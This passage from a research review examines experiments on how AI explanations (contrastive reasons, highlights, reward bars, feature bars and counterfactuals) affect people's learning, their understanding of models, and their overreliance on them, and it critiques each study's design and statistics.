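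Buçinca and colleagues analysed the results of 628 people recruited online. Participants chose exercises for five people without help, for 14 with their group's help and for five more without help. The AI in this experiment was a simulation that was right about 71% of the time. The scores on the last five choices, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, were:

| Help during the middle 14 choices | Correct afterwards, without help |
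|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Recommendation and one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

Guessing would score 14%. People who saw the contrast with the predicted mistake later scored eight percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations. The difference was significant and equal to about a third of a standard deviation, or less than half a question on the five-question test. One-sided explanations were not significantly better than no AI, which agrees with the first food experiment.

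This result is firmer evidence than the chess study that the content of a reason matters. Both groups got the same recommendations from the same AI, and the contrastive text leaves out whatever the two exercises have in common, so extra length can't explain its success. Buçinca and colleagues expected it to work partly because it is shorter.

It is less certain that predicting the mistake helped. People shown a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise scored six points lower, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that all seven exercises on the list were sensible, so even a random one was worth considering. The contrast with people's own first answers was not significantly better than the one-sided explanation, although it needs no prediction and so should have worked best. People who got this contrast also felt less competent and less free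 in their choices. The researchers suggest that it came across as criticism.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided or contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted human mistake. Accuracy on those choices averaged 14% across the groups with AI, compared with 29% for people without it. Whenever the AI erred, it recommended the likely human mistake, so its explanation supported a poor choice, and some people will have seen arguments for a belief they needed to give up.

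The design also calls for caution because a "correct" answer was whatever scored highest under the expert's weights, so learning here meant adopting one specialist's priorities. The researchers removed people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which may have made those groups look better relative to people without AI. This should not have affected the comparison between kinds of explanation. The benefit varied between people. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right after seeing the predicted contrast, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

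### Right answers with wrong reasons

If the content of a reason can improve learning, wrong content might harm it. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people in four groups of 40. Participants classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six alone, then twelve with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone.

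GPT-4o provided the help, and the researchers checked beforehand that all its classifications were right. One group saw only the classification, and another also saw up to three sentences of correct reasons. A third saw wrong reasons, which pointed to things visible in the picture but described features of a different architectural style, so participants could not catch the error just by looking for something missing from the building. The fourth group had no AI.

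At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions for correctness, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

| Group | Before | Middle 12 pictures | Afterwards, alone | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct reasons | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
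| Answer and wrong reasons | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

(The "before" scores follow from the final scores and gains that Spitzer and colleagues report.)

The paper's data support a weaker claim than its abstract, which describes a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's ability to do the task after the AI is gone. People who had read wrong reasons scored nine points lower afterwards than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). Those who had read wrong reasons scored only two points lower than people who had seen no reasons, which was not close to significant. They had improved by 11 points since the start, while people without AI had dropped by three. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the data do not support their prediction about task performance.

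The written descriptions are better evidence that people learned flawed strategies. Those who had read wrong reasons described the styles worst. Their descriptions were significantly worse than those of people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly worse than those of people who had read correct reasons or had no AI. Wrong reasons therefore seem to have affected how well people could describe the styles more than how well they could recognise them. Participants may have learned the general look of each style from twelve correctly labelled pictures but attributed it to the wrong features.

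Spitzer and colleagues also argue that wrong reasons harmed retention, because scores in that group fell steeply when the AI's help ended. But scores fell by 22.7 points with wrong reasons and 22.5 with answers only, so the wrong reasons can hardly have caused the drop. Both groups had scored high because they could copy a perfect AI, and they lost that advantage when the help ended. While the help lasted, participants who read wrong reasons did get significantly fewer of the twelve pictures right than those who read correct reasons, because they more often rejected the AI's correct answers.

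Several features of the experiment may have kept the damage small. Participants read correct descriptions of the three styles at the start and could reopen them while the AI was helping. The whole study took them about 15 minutes. Because all the AI's answers were right, they could do well by remembering the labels and ignoring the text. When an AI is sometimes wrong, people need it to give good reasons so they can notice its errors, and false reasons could do more harm.

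Correct reasons also look less helpful once starting scores are taken into account. People who read them had the highest final score, but they had started about seven points ahead of people who saw only the answers. Both groups improved by almost the same amount, 13.7 and 13.8 points.

Answers alone don't always teach as well as they did in the architecture task. Highlighted moves in chess brought no significant gain. Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had people play a game in which they intercept moving targets, and found that an AI's suggestions neither harmed nor improved learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report harm in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The architecture task was unusually well suited to learning from answers, because each answer worked as a correct label and there were only three styles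 to learn. Reasons can add little when a dozen labelled examples are enough to teach the categories.

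## Experiments on whether people understand the model

Someone who has learned to judge reviews well may still not know how a classifier treats the word "problems". Qu and colleagues tested this knowledge of the classifier by showing 300 people words that it counted in a direction few readers would expect. Some participants also saw the direction for each word, and others saw how reviewers used it.

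### Finding the odd words

Qu and colleagues used reviews from five categories of Amazon products, including car products and pet supplies. For each category, they trained a classifier on 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews. The classifier gives every word a fixed positive or negative weight, and they kept the 200 words with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest.

Many of these words, such as "great" and "terrible", are unsurprising. To find surprising ones, the researchers used BART, a language model that can estimate whether one statement follows from another. BART estimated the probability that a word is positive in reviews of a given kind of product. A word qualified as unintuitive if the classifier counted it as positive and BART's estimate was below 0.2, or if the classifier counted it as negative and BART's estimate was above 0.8. Words with estimates between 0.2 and 0.8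 also qualified, so some were merely ambiguous. The researchers then kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

BART's estimates are useful here only if they match human intuition. To check this, each participant first rated ten other words as positive, negative or "not sure". Across 600 words, these ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates.

Whether a word counts as positive or negative often depends on what buyers mention. "Fit" is negative in reviews of car products because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" is positive for car products, where buyers write that installation took only a few minutes, but negative for pet supplies, where they write about how soon a product broke.

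### Charts, reviews and phrases

The researchers built three tools to explain the odd words. One was a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative. Another was a list of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. The third was a set of typical phrases, which a program collected in three steps:

1. It takes a training review with the word in it and adds neighbouring words on the left and right, up to five on each side.
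2. BART rates each of the resulting phrases, and the program keeps the shortest one that has a probability above 0.8 of expressing the review's sentiment.
3. From all the phrases it has kept, the program picks the most frequent, then adds others that are frequent but differ in meaning from those it has already picked.

For "problems", the positive phrases included "without any problems" and "no more problems", and the negative ones included "problems with" and "problems since". Participants saw up to five phrases for each sentiment, with three sample reviews for each phrase.

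One group of 50 people had no tool. Five other groups of 50 had just the chart, just the reviews, just the phrases, both the reviews and the chart, or both the phrases and the chart. The two groups with combined tools also saw how many reviews there were of each sentiment or with each phrase.

Like a highlight, the chart doesn't give reasons, but it does show which prediction each word supports. The phrases are close to reasons, although readers have to infer that someone who writes "without any problems" is a satisfied buyer. They can help explain why a buyer seems satisfied, but not how the classifier decides, because it doesn't use phrases.

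### Knowing the direction and knowing why

Each participant judged four odd words. For each word, they moved a slider towards "positive" or "negative", with no neutral midpoint, and listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way. They also said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. Qu and colleagues scored whether the slider direction matched the classifier's, and applied a stricter test that also required a "yes" to the question about strong evidence. They also calculated the share of listed uses that were valid.

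Without tools, people got the direction right 50% of the time and passed the stricter test 25% of the time. Coin flips would give the same scores. The table shows where each tool produced a significant improvement over having none:

| Help on screen | Correct direction | Correct direction and "yes" | Valid uses of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Better | Better | No significant gain |
| Reviews | No significant gain | Better | Better |
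| Phrases | Better | No significant gain (p = 0.056) | Better |
| Reviews and chart | Better | Better | No significant gain |
| Phrases and chart | Better | Better | Better |

People who had only the chart could state the direction but were not significantly better at describing how a reviewer would use the word. Qu and colleagues warn that a statistic alone may lead people to accept what a model does without understanding it. Participants with only the chart seem to have noticed their lack of understanding, since they did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without tools did. People with either combination did rate it higher. No tool made people more confident in their answers.

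Only the combination of phrases and chart improved all three scores. Qu and colleagues conclude that combinations work best, which is plausible, but they compared each group only with the group that had no tools, so they did not test whether the combination beat the phrases alone or the chart alone.

The design explains some of the split in the results. The tools stayed on screen during the questions, so people with the chart could read the direction off it, and people with phrases or reviews could copy a valid use of the word. The researchers also judged each use against the direction the participant had chosen. Someone who wrongly took "problems" to be a negative sign and wrote "had problems with the charger" would get full marks for that use. A high score therefore shows that people could connect a word with a sentiment, though not necessarily the sentiment the classifier had learned.

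The most informative result is that phrases alone helped people get the direction right. These participants saw phrases for both sentiments, without counts, so the display did not give them the answer. They must have judged which set was more typical of real reviews. Participants could have made the same judgment from the 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, but those take much longer to read and did not significantly help.

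The last question was weaker than it looks, because the right answer was "yes" for every word. Someone who approved of everything would score as well as someone who understood the model. Reading real reviews may have made people readier to say "yes", which could explain why reviews improved scores on the stricter test without significantly improving judgements of direction. The study can't show whether phrases would help people reject a bad feature, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues.

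The study also differs from the usual use of highlights in that no group saw a whole review with the important words marked. Nobody had to predict the classifier's output for a new review either, so the experiment could not detect the mistake in the invented example of 1,000 reviews, where knowing the reason leads someone to mispredict the classifier.

### How people accounted for the odd words

Participants listed 3,447 uses in all, and 3,030 were just examples of what a reviewer might write. Another 347 explained the word's meaning or typical use ("heavy means sturdy"). In 56, participants considered why a reviewer would mention the thing at all. One wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works", the same kind of explanation Qu and colleagues give for "fit". In 11, participants used grammar. One noted that "lasted" is in the past tense and so implies that the product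 has stopped working, and another that the singular "star" is less likely to be praise than "five stars". In the last three, participants only cited the chart.

These accounts show that ordinary shoppers can produce thoughtful reasons for strange features, but not that the reasons are true. The coders checked that each reason was relevant but did not check it against the reviews, and people can also find reasons for words highlighted at random. "Heavy" may well be positive because buyers associate weight with sturdiness, but that could equally be an invented reason that sounds right. Qu and colleagues pooled all six groups for this analysis, so it doesn't show whether people with phrases gave better accounts than people with none.

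### Highlights and expected rewards in a game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, combined highlights with another kind of explanation. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and had them study an agent that played a simple war game. The agent was a tank that chose which of several objects on a map to attack. It had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games, from the points it won or lost.

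For every possible attack, the agent estimates the points that will follow. It keeps separate estimates for six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one, and adds them:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

where s is the position in the game, a is the attack and each Q is an expected number of points. The agent then makes the attack with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking a large fort would bring 90 points for damage and 60 for destruction but cost 70 through harm to friendly forts, for a total of 80. Attacking a small fort would bring 40 and 70 and cost 20, for a total of 90. The agent attacks the small fort, and bars showing the separate estimates reveal that it does so because the losses are smaller.

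The highlights were saliency maps, which coloured objects more brightly the more they affected the expected reward. To measure this, a program changed one property of one object, for instance by turning an enemy into a friend, and recorded how much the expected reward changed. Like single-colour highlights on text, the saliency maps did not show whether the property raised or lowered the expected reward.

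One group saw the saliency maps, one saw the reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote how they thought the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly for four facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

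Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). This doesn't prove that people need both. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, those who saw them wrote significantly better descriptions (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The group with both also saw up to four rows of saliency maps at each decision, while the group with maps alone saw one, so the two groups differed in the number of maps as well as in whether they saw reward bars.

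People learned some things from the bars that would be hard to get from a highlight. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen bars, although the bars made this easy by displaying expected scores. A better example is that eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties it had no reason to predict. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and it still predicted that it would lose points this way even though it no longer made such attacks by choice.

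A reward bar gives part of a reason. It shows what the agent stands to gain or lose, which is the purpose that Jacovi and Goldberg say people look for in an explanation, but not why a feature of the position, such as an object's health, leads to that gain or loss. The saliency map marks the health as important without linking it to an outcome, so participants who had both still had to make this connection themselves. Bars and maps both come from the agent's own calculation, so neither adds outside knowledge, whereas a written reason could.

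Better descriptions of the agent did not lead to better predictions of its actions. No explanation was best across the 14 decisions, and no group's predictions clearly improved as the game went on. At three of the decisions, people who saw both the bars and the maps did worst, and people who saw neither did best. Some people who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen, while someone without explanations could correctly guess that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People who saw the bars also found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only the maps.

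The bars did help when the agent's behaviour was counterintuitive. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, whereas most participants expected it to defend a friendly city from a tank. In the three positions with an enemy tank, the two groups that saw bars predicted the agent's move more accurately than the two that didn't, though all four groups did badly in two of those positions.

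### Adding up the bars

People can use an explanation to predict a model's answer in several ways, some of which require very little knowledge of the model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted which of two labels an AI would give to wines, forests or people's incomes, from five features each. Students saw no explanation, unsigned bars showing each feature's importance, or signed bars that also showed which label each feature favoured. The unsigned bars left out any feature that counted against the AI's answer.

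With signed bars, all the students used much the same strategy, comparing the bars for each label and choosing the label with more in its favour. With unsigned bars, their strategies varied. Some students concentrated on the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values for those features. Others guessed from experience which label each feature supported, then added up the bars as if they had signs. A few ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as one label appearing whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol. That strategy is unsound because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some stopped using the bars, including one student who found that relying on them "sometimes [...] was wrong anyway".

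The researchers then ran a larger online study with 335 people, after excluding 165 others who had failed a check on whether they could read the display. Participants practised on ten cases with feedback and were tested on 18 cases with their group's explanation and 18 without it, then repeated the whole procedure. The test hid the AI's answers. The percentages correct were:

| Data | Never had an explanation | Unsigned bars on screen | Signed bars on screen | Unsigned bars removed | Signed bars removed |
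|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| Forest | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Wine | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

Signed bars on screen were significantly better than no explanation for all three datasets, while unsigned bars were significantly better only for the income dataset. This agrees with Lai and colleagues' results for highlights with and without a direction.

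However, the scores with signed bars are weak evidence that people understand the model. The contributions should add up to the model's output, so anyone who can compare the lengths of the red and blue bars can usually read off the answer. On the forest data, people scored almost 95% with the signed bars in view and about 57% without them, which was no better than people who had never seen an explanation.

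Bin Rawshan and colleagues state in their main text that people who had trained with explanations did significantly better once the explanations were gone, which would mean they had learned something lasting about the model. Their appendix supports this in only one of six comparisons, unsigned bars on the wine data. But the study was poorly suited to detecting such effects, because the researchers assigned only about one participant in seven, or some 16 people per dataset, to the group without explanations. With so few people, the 11-point advantage of signed bars on the income data might be real and still not reach significance.

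To estimate how common each strategy was in the larger group, the researchers built computer models of the strategies and found which one best matched each person's answers. An estimated 37% to 39% of people who could see unsigned bars guessed the signs and added the bars up, while 22% to 35% ignored them. When the signed bars disappeared, an estimated 32% to 65% of people kept trying to add up contributions from memory, and the rest relied on a few features they thought mattered. The researchers inferred these strategies from patterns of right and wrong answers, since nobody in the online study described their reasoning. Among people with unsigned bars, those whose answers fitted the adding strategy predicted the AI best.

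Neither kind of bar included a reason, so CoAX shows only how much is gained by adding a direction to an importance score.

### Predicting well with the wrong idea

A person can also predict a model's answers correctly while being wrong about how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used made-up line graphs so that participants could not rely on common sense. A simulated AI sorted the graphs into class A or class B, and a coloured band marked the stretch of each graph that had supposedly decided the answer. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more from the graph and the band.

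The researchers also varied how faithful the highlight was. For some participants it covered exactly the right stretch, and for others it overlapped with that stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. People made worse predictions at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. Less faithful highlights reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

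Even when the highlights were fully correct, only some participants predicted much better than chance. The highlights showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what mattered about that part of the line. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI had used, some participants with accurate predictions described the wrong one. Participants' ratings matched actual performance only when the highlights were fully correct, so they could not replace a test. A written reason could have named the pattern, but no group received one.

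In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared highlights with written reasons in a test of forward simulation, but they used a language model in place of human participants. Three small language models first answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of that model's first answer.

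Naming the most important word in the passage changed the accuracy of these predictions by at most about one percentage point, and not always for the better. Quoting the most important sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. The justifications that the small models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4 points, while the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering raised it by 18 to 24 points, the largest effect in the study.

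Much of that gain probably came from information about the task. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning of one model, Llama 3, and asked it to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy rose by 18 points on average, compared with 24 when it predicted Llama 3. Good reasoning about a passage helps a reader find the right answer, which is often the answer any of the models will give. Only the remaining six points can reflect something specific to Llama 3. A person given such a reason might likewise predict a model well because they had understood the question, and then predict wrongly whenever the model made a mistake.

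## Studies of the reasons people invent for unexplained highlights

When a system highlights a feature without giving a reason, some readers invent one. Lai and colleagues observed graduate students making up reasons for highlighted words that puzzled them. The shoppers in the study by Qu and colleagues, when asked, wrote sensible explanations of why a word like "heavy" might count as praise. An invented reason can be correct, but the highlight doesn't show whether it is. The main studies of how people explain such highlights to themselves date from 2021 to 2023, and none used a system that could give a reason when asked.

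### From a marked word to a story

Take again the buyer who wrote, "Fitted it in ten minutes and have had no problems." Suppose a reader sees only a highlight on "problems", marked as evidence for a positive review. She might go through five steps:

1. She notices the word and the direction in which it counts.
2. She compares this with what she would expect, which is that "problems" belongs in a complaint.
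3. She searches her own knowledge for something that would make the two fit.
4. She settles on an account that does, for example that buyers mention problems once the seller has put them right.
5. She acts on the account by accepting the prediction, or by applying the same idea to the next review.

When the highlighted word is unsurprising, such as "great", she can skip the search and may never notice that she, not the system, supplied the reason. This sequence combines findings from several studies, each of which observed only part of it.

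Readers can invent three different things at step 4:

| What the reader invents | Example for "problems" | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A reason the feature matters in the world | Buyers mention problems that the seller has fixed | Reading the reviews that contain the word |
| A method or motive of the model | The AI reads whole phrases and noticed the "no" | Examining how the model calculates |
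| An excuse for an odd output | The AI must know something about this product that I don't | Finding out what information the AI had |

Readers who invent a false reason about the world learn the task less well, and those who form a false idea of the model's method understand the model less well. Making excuses for the model's answer doesn't necessarily harm either kind of learning, but it can lead to overreliance, because readers accept an answer they had reason to question.

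### Thinking aloud about salaries and professions

Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to 26 people reason about an AI's explanations. (Chen, Feng and colleagues, who proved theorems about when intuition can expose an AI's errors, are a different team.) Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using nine details such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read a short online biography and judged whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The AI for each task was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. On new data, the income model was right 81% of the time and the biography model 75%.

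LIME generated the feature-based explanations. For income, these were bars that pointed right for details that raised the predicted income and left for details that lowered it. For biographies, words that supported the predicted profession were red, and words that supported another were blue. The alternative explanation was a pair of similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

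Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's predictions, eight with each kind of explanation, and said what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong on six of the 16, to see how people responded to its mistakes.

Some participants gave a feature a narrower meaning than it had in the data. Several who saw the occupation "engineer" thought of a particular type of engineer and judged the size of the bar accordingly. Others made up features that were not on the screen. For example, they combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage", then objected that the AI gave age too little weight. One participant saw the prediction "professor" alongside highlighted medical words, thought "it could be medical professor", and accepted the answer. The model had no category for medical professors, so the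 participant had supplied the link, though it may have been correct.

Participants also had theories about how the AI worked. Those with machine learning experience sometimes discounted a prediction because they believed AI is bad at considering several features together. A random forest can use combinations of features, but LIME draws a separate bar for each one, which may have encouraged this belief.

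How much an explanation changed people's minds depended on how sure they already were. One participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay said they would ignore the prediction. Participants with only a weak hunch studied the explanation more closely and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or could not make sense of it. One of them looked at the bars for a long time, said the result "doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and went with the AI because the occupation was unfamiliar.

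Similar cases gave people more information for revising their beliefs. One participant first thought a biography described a psychologist. The participant then noticed that a similar case mentioned the same organisation, worked out that the organisation was connected with teaching, and changed the answer to "teacher". The similar case was shown with its true answer, so the participant had evidence for the change.

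The percentages of correct answers were:

| Task and cases | Alone | With bars or coloured words | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Income, cases the AI got wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| Biographies, cases the AI got wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

(The figures for the AI's errors follow from counts in the paper.)

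When the AI was wrong, people who saw bars or coloured words did much worse than they had done alone. The drop was statistically significant for biographies and marginal for income (p = 0.09), and Valerie Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat all these tests as exploratory. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the prediction alone might have caused some or all of the drop.

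The comparison with similar cases is fairer because people saw a prediction either way, but the similar cases also showed where the AI had recently been wrong, which the bars and coloured words did not. In this set, whenever the AI had misjudged both similar cases, it had also misjudged the case in question, so those errors could have warned people that its prediction was wrong.

Participants' remarks also suggest how much invented reasons contributed to the errors. In 31 decisions, a participant who had been right alone then saw a wrong AI prediction explained with bars or coloured words, and in 18 of these the participant gave up the right answer. In eight of the 18, the participant admitted having little idea. In four, the participant disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. In the other six, the participant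 agreed with the explanation, and only these six are consistent with participants being persuaded by a reason they had invented for the highlight.

The highlights may also have done harm before participants invented reasons for them. One participant complained that coloured words made them "think less", and another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. A reader who does this knows less about the case and so has less to test a reason against.

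Think-aloud remarks can show that people reason in a certain way, but not how often they do so when nobody is listening. The moderator prompted participants who fell silent, and people who have to comment on a coloured word may come up with reasons they would not otherwise have thought of. The participants were also unusual, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

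Such remarks are even weaker evidence of harm. People may decide first and think of a reason afterwards, so the reason they give may not be why they made the decision. The researchers recorded what kinds of reasoning people used, but did not check whether each reason was true. To show that inventing a reason causes errors, an experiment would have to get some people to invent reasons, keep others from doing so, and compare their decisions. Participants also talked only during the part with AI, so the comparison with their unaided judgements cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of talking.

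### Meaning read into unlabelled numbers

When a participant guesses at an AI's method, it is usually hard to say how wrong the guess is. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, avoided this difficulty by showing people three robots that all had the same method. In each video, a robot crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. Like the tank in the game studied by Anderson and colleagues, it took the action with the highest estimated reward. The three robots made identical moves and differed only in how they accounted for them:

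- one gave reasons in everyday language
- one announced each move, as in "I will move right"
- one displayed its estimates as bare numbers, with no label to show what they measured or which action each belonged to

The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. They watched each robot succeed once and fail once. They then ranked the robots on intelligence, understandability and three other qualities, and justified each ranking in writing.

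The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Both differences were significant. Many took the numbers as a sign that this robot followed an algorithm, although the others did too. One expected that it "should theoretically succeed more than the others". Another said it was "trying very hard" because it provided mathematical evidence for its moves.

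The students also believed they could use the numbers to find faults. A few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest value, and even fewer guessed what the values were. But the numbers show only that the robot rated one action above another, not why it did so, which someone repairing the robot would need to know.

People without AI training ranked the announcing robot above the one with numbers on four of the five qualities. On the fifth, intelligence, they had no significant preference among the three robots. Some thought the robot with numbers was intelligent because numbers are precise, or because they assumed a message they couldn't follow must come from a superior mind. One participant said, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." People who reason this way won't criticize a system for being unclear, because they take the lack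 of clarity as a sign of intelligence.

The study is convincing evidence that people can see a difference in method where none exists, but less convincing evidence that they do so unprompted. The questionnaire did not allow ties, so participants who saw no difference in intelligence still had to rank the robots and then defend the ranking in writing. The two groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of online workers.

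The reasons a system gave were not always a true account of its method either. The robot that spoke in everyday language used software trained to produce what a person might say while making the same moves. Its reasons were plausible but invented, and did not describe the calculation behind its moves. The AI students still ranked it first on all five qualities, and several participants praised its humour and personality.

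### Importance read into random colours

A reader may also misjudge how important a highlighted feature is, so that any reason she invents for it explains the wrong thing. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues measured this misreading in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed 50 online workers 150 short English sentences from reviews, with each word highlighted in a shade of red. A darker shade supposedly meant that the word had counted more when an AI judged the sentence's sentiment. In fact, there was no AI, and a program had chosen the shades at random. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the AI.

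The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings. In simplified form, it treats perceived importance as a sum of curves:

perceived importance = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the person and the sentence

Each curve shows how the ratings change with one property while the model holds the others constant. If people judged importance by the shade alone, every curve except f₁ would be flat.

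Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people had broadly understood the display, but several other factors also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may have occurred because longer words have a larger coloured background. Ratings were also lower in long sentences and rose gradually over the course of the experiment. A word seemed more important when its neighbours were paler, even if its own shade stayed the same. A later paper, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), examines this effect.

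The effects of word length and sentence length have more to do with how people see the text than with reasons they invent. The effect of word meaning comes closest to invention. When words were highlighted in the same shade, participants gave higher ratings to those with a strongly positive or negative meaning than to neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered an easier question, which was what words they themselves would use to judge the sentence. This fits the theory of Jacovi and Goldberg, who also worked on this study.

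That result has less support than the effect of word length, which appeared again in two further experiments. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in a supposed fact-checking task. The other, with 60 people, replaced the random shades with attributions from a real sentiment model. It found no significant effect of the strength of a word's sentiment, and the German experiment did not test for one. The experiment with real attributions may have missed a small effect, however, because only a third of its ratings used the ordinary coloured display. The rest used two alternative displays, including a bar chart that removed the effect of word length.

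This study offers only limited evidence that people make up wrong reasons for random highlights, because participants rated importance and nobody asked them for reasons. They could add comments, and a few of those the paper prints contain invented accounts of the AI. One participant wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice" a surname with hardly any colour. Another decided from the uncoloured gaps between words that the AI must judge each word by itself. Both accounts were false, since no AI had read the sentences. Others did not follow the highlights, including one participant who could not see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3 even though it was red. The paper prints a selection of comments without counting how many were of each type, so they show that people invent such accounts, but not how often.

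### From a prediction to advice for a friend

A reader can also correctly understand what a model relied on but still draw a false conclusion about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with 364 people in two experiments, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Like a highlight, it identifies a feature that matters to the model but gives no reason for the feature to matter.

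Participants imagined that a friend called Tom wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, which the researchers had chosen to represent three types: those that plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree; those with no obvious link to pay, such as an office plant; and those that are likely results of high pay but unlikely causes of it, such as a penthouse flat.

The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100: whether people with, say, an office plant tend to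 earn more, and whether Tom should get one in the hope of raising his salary.

One question measured beliefs about prediction, and the other measured beliefs about causes. Learning that the AI used a factor made people expect a stronger link between that factor and salary, and the counterfactuals did not significantly strengthen this expectation. But the counterfactuals did make people significantly more willing to recommend that Tom act, while the prediction alone did not. This increase appeared for most factors, though not for the degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already thought worth pursuing.

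This is the clearest evidence that an explanation of a model can turn into a belief about the world, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and the control group shows what they would have believed anyway. How the change came about is less certain. People who saw the counterfactuals learned that each factor would raise the predicted salary, whereas the prediction group never learned whether a factor raised or lowered it. Some participants may also have taken the sentence about the office plant as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The paper does not report whether people invented reasons why a plant could increase someone's pay, or what those reasons were.

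The second experiment, with 271 people, tested a correction by having half of the participants in each group read a note that correlation is not causation. In the explanation group, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations and not the actual causes of a higher salary. The counterfactuals again made people more willing to recommend action when there was no note. Adding the note significantly reduced their willingness, to a level not significantly different from that of people who had seen only the prediction.

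A plain warning can therefore help, at least for a few minutes. Participants in the experiment read it on its own page and saw a reminder before the questions, so it got more attention than small print usually does. The baseline was also less clean this time, because the prediction alone made people more willing to recommend action than the control group was. The warning covered only what people should not conclude. It did not explain why an office plant might go with a higher salary, so anyone who wanted a reason still had to invent one.

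### Causal stories and a mark in the wrong place

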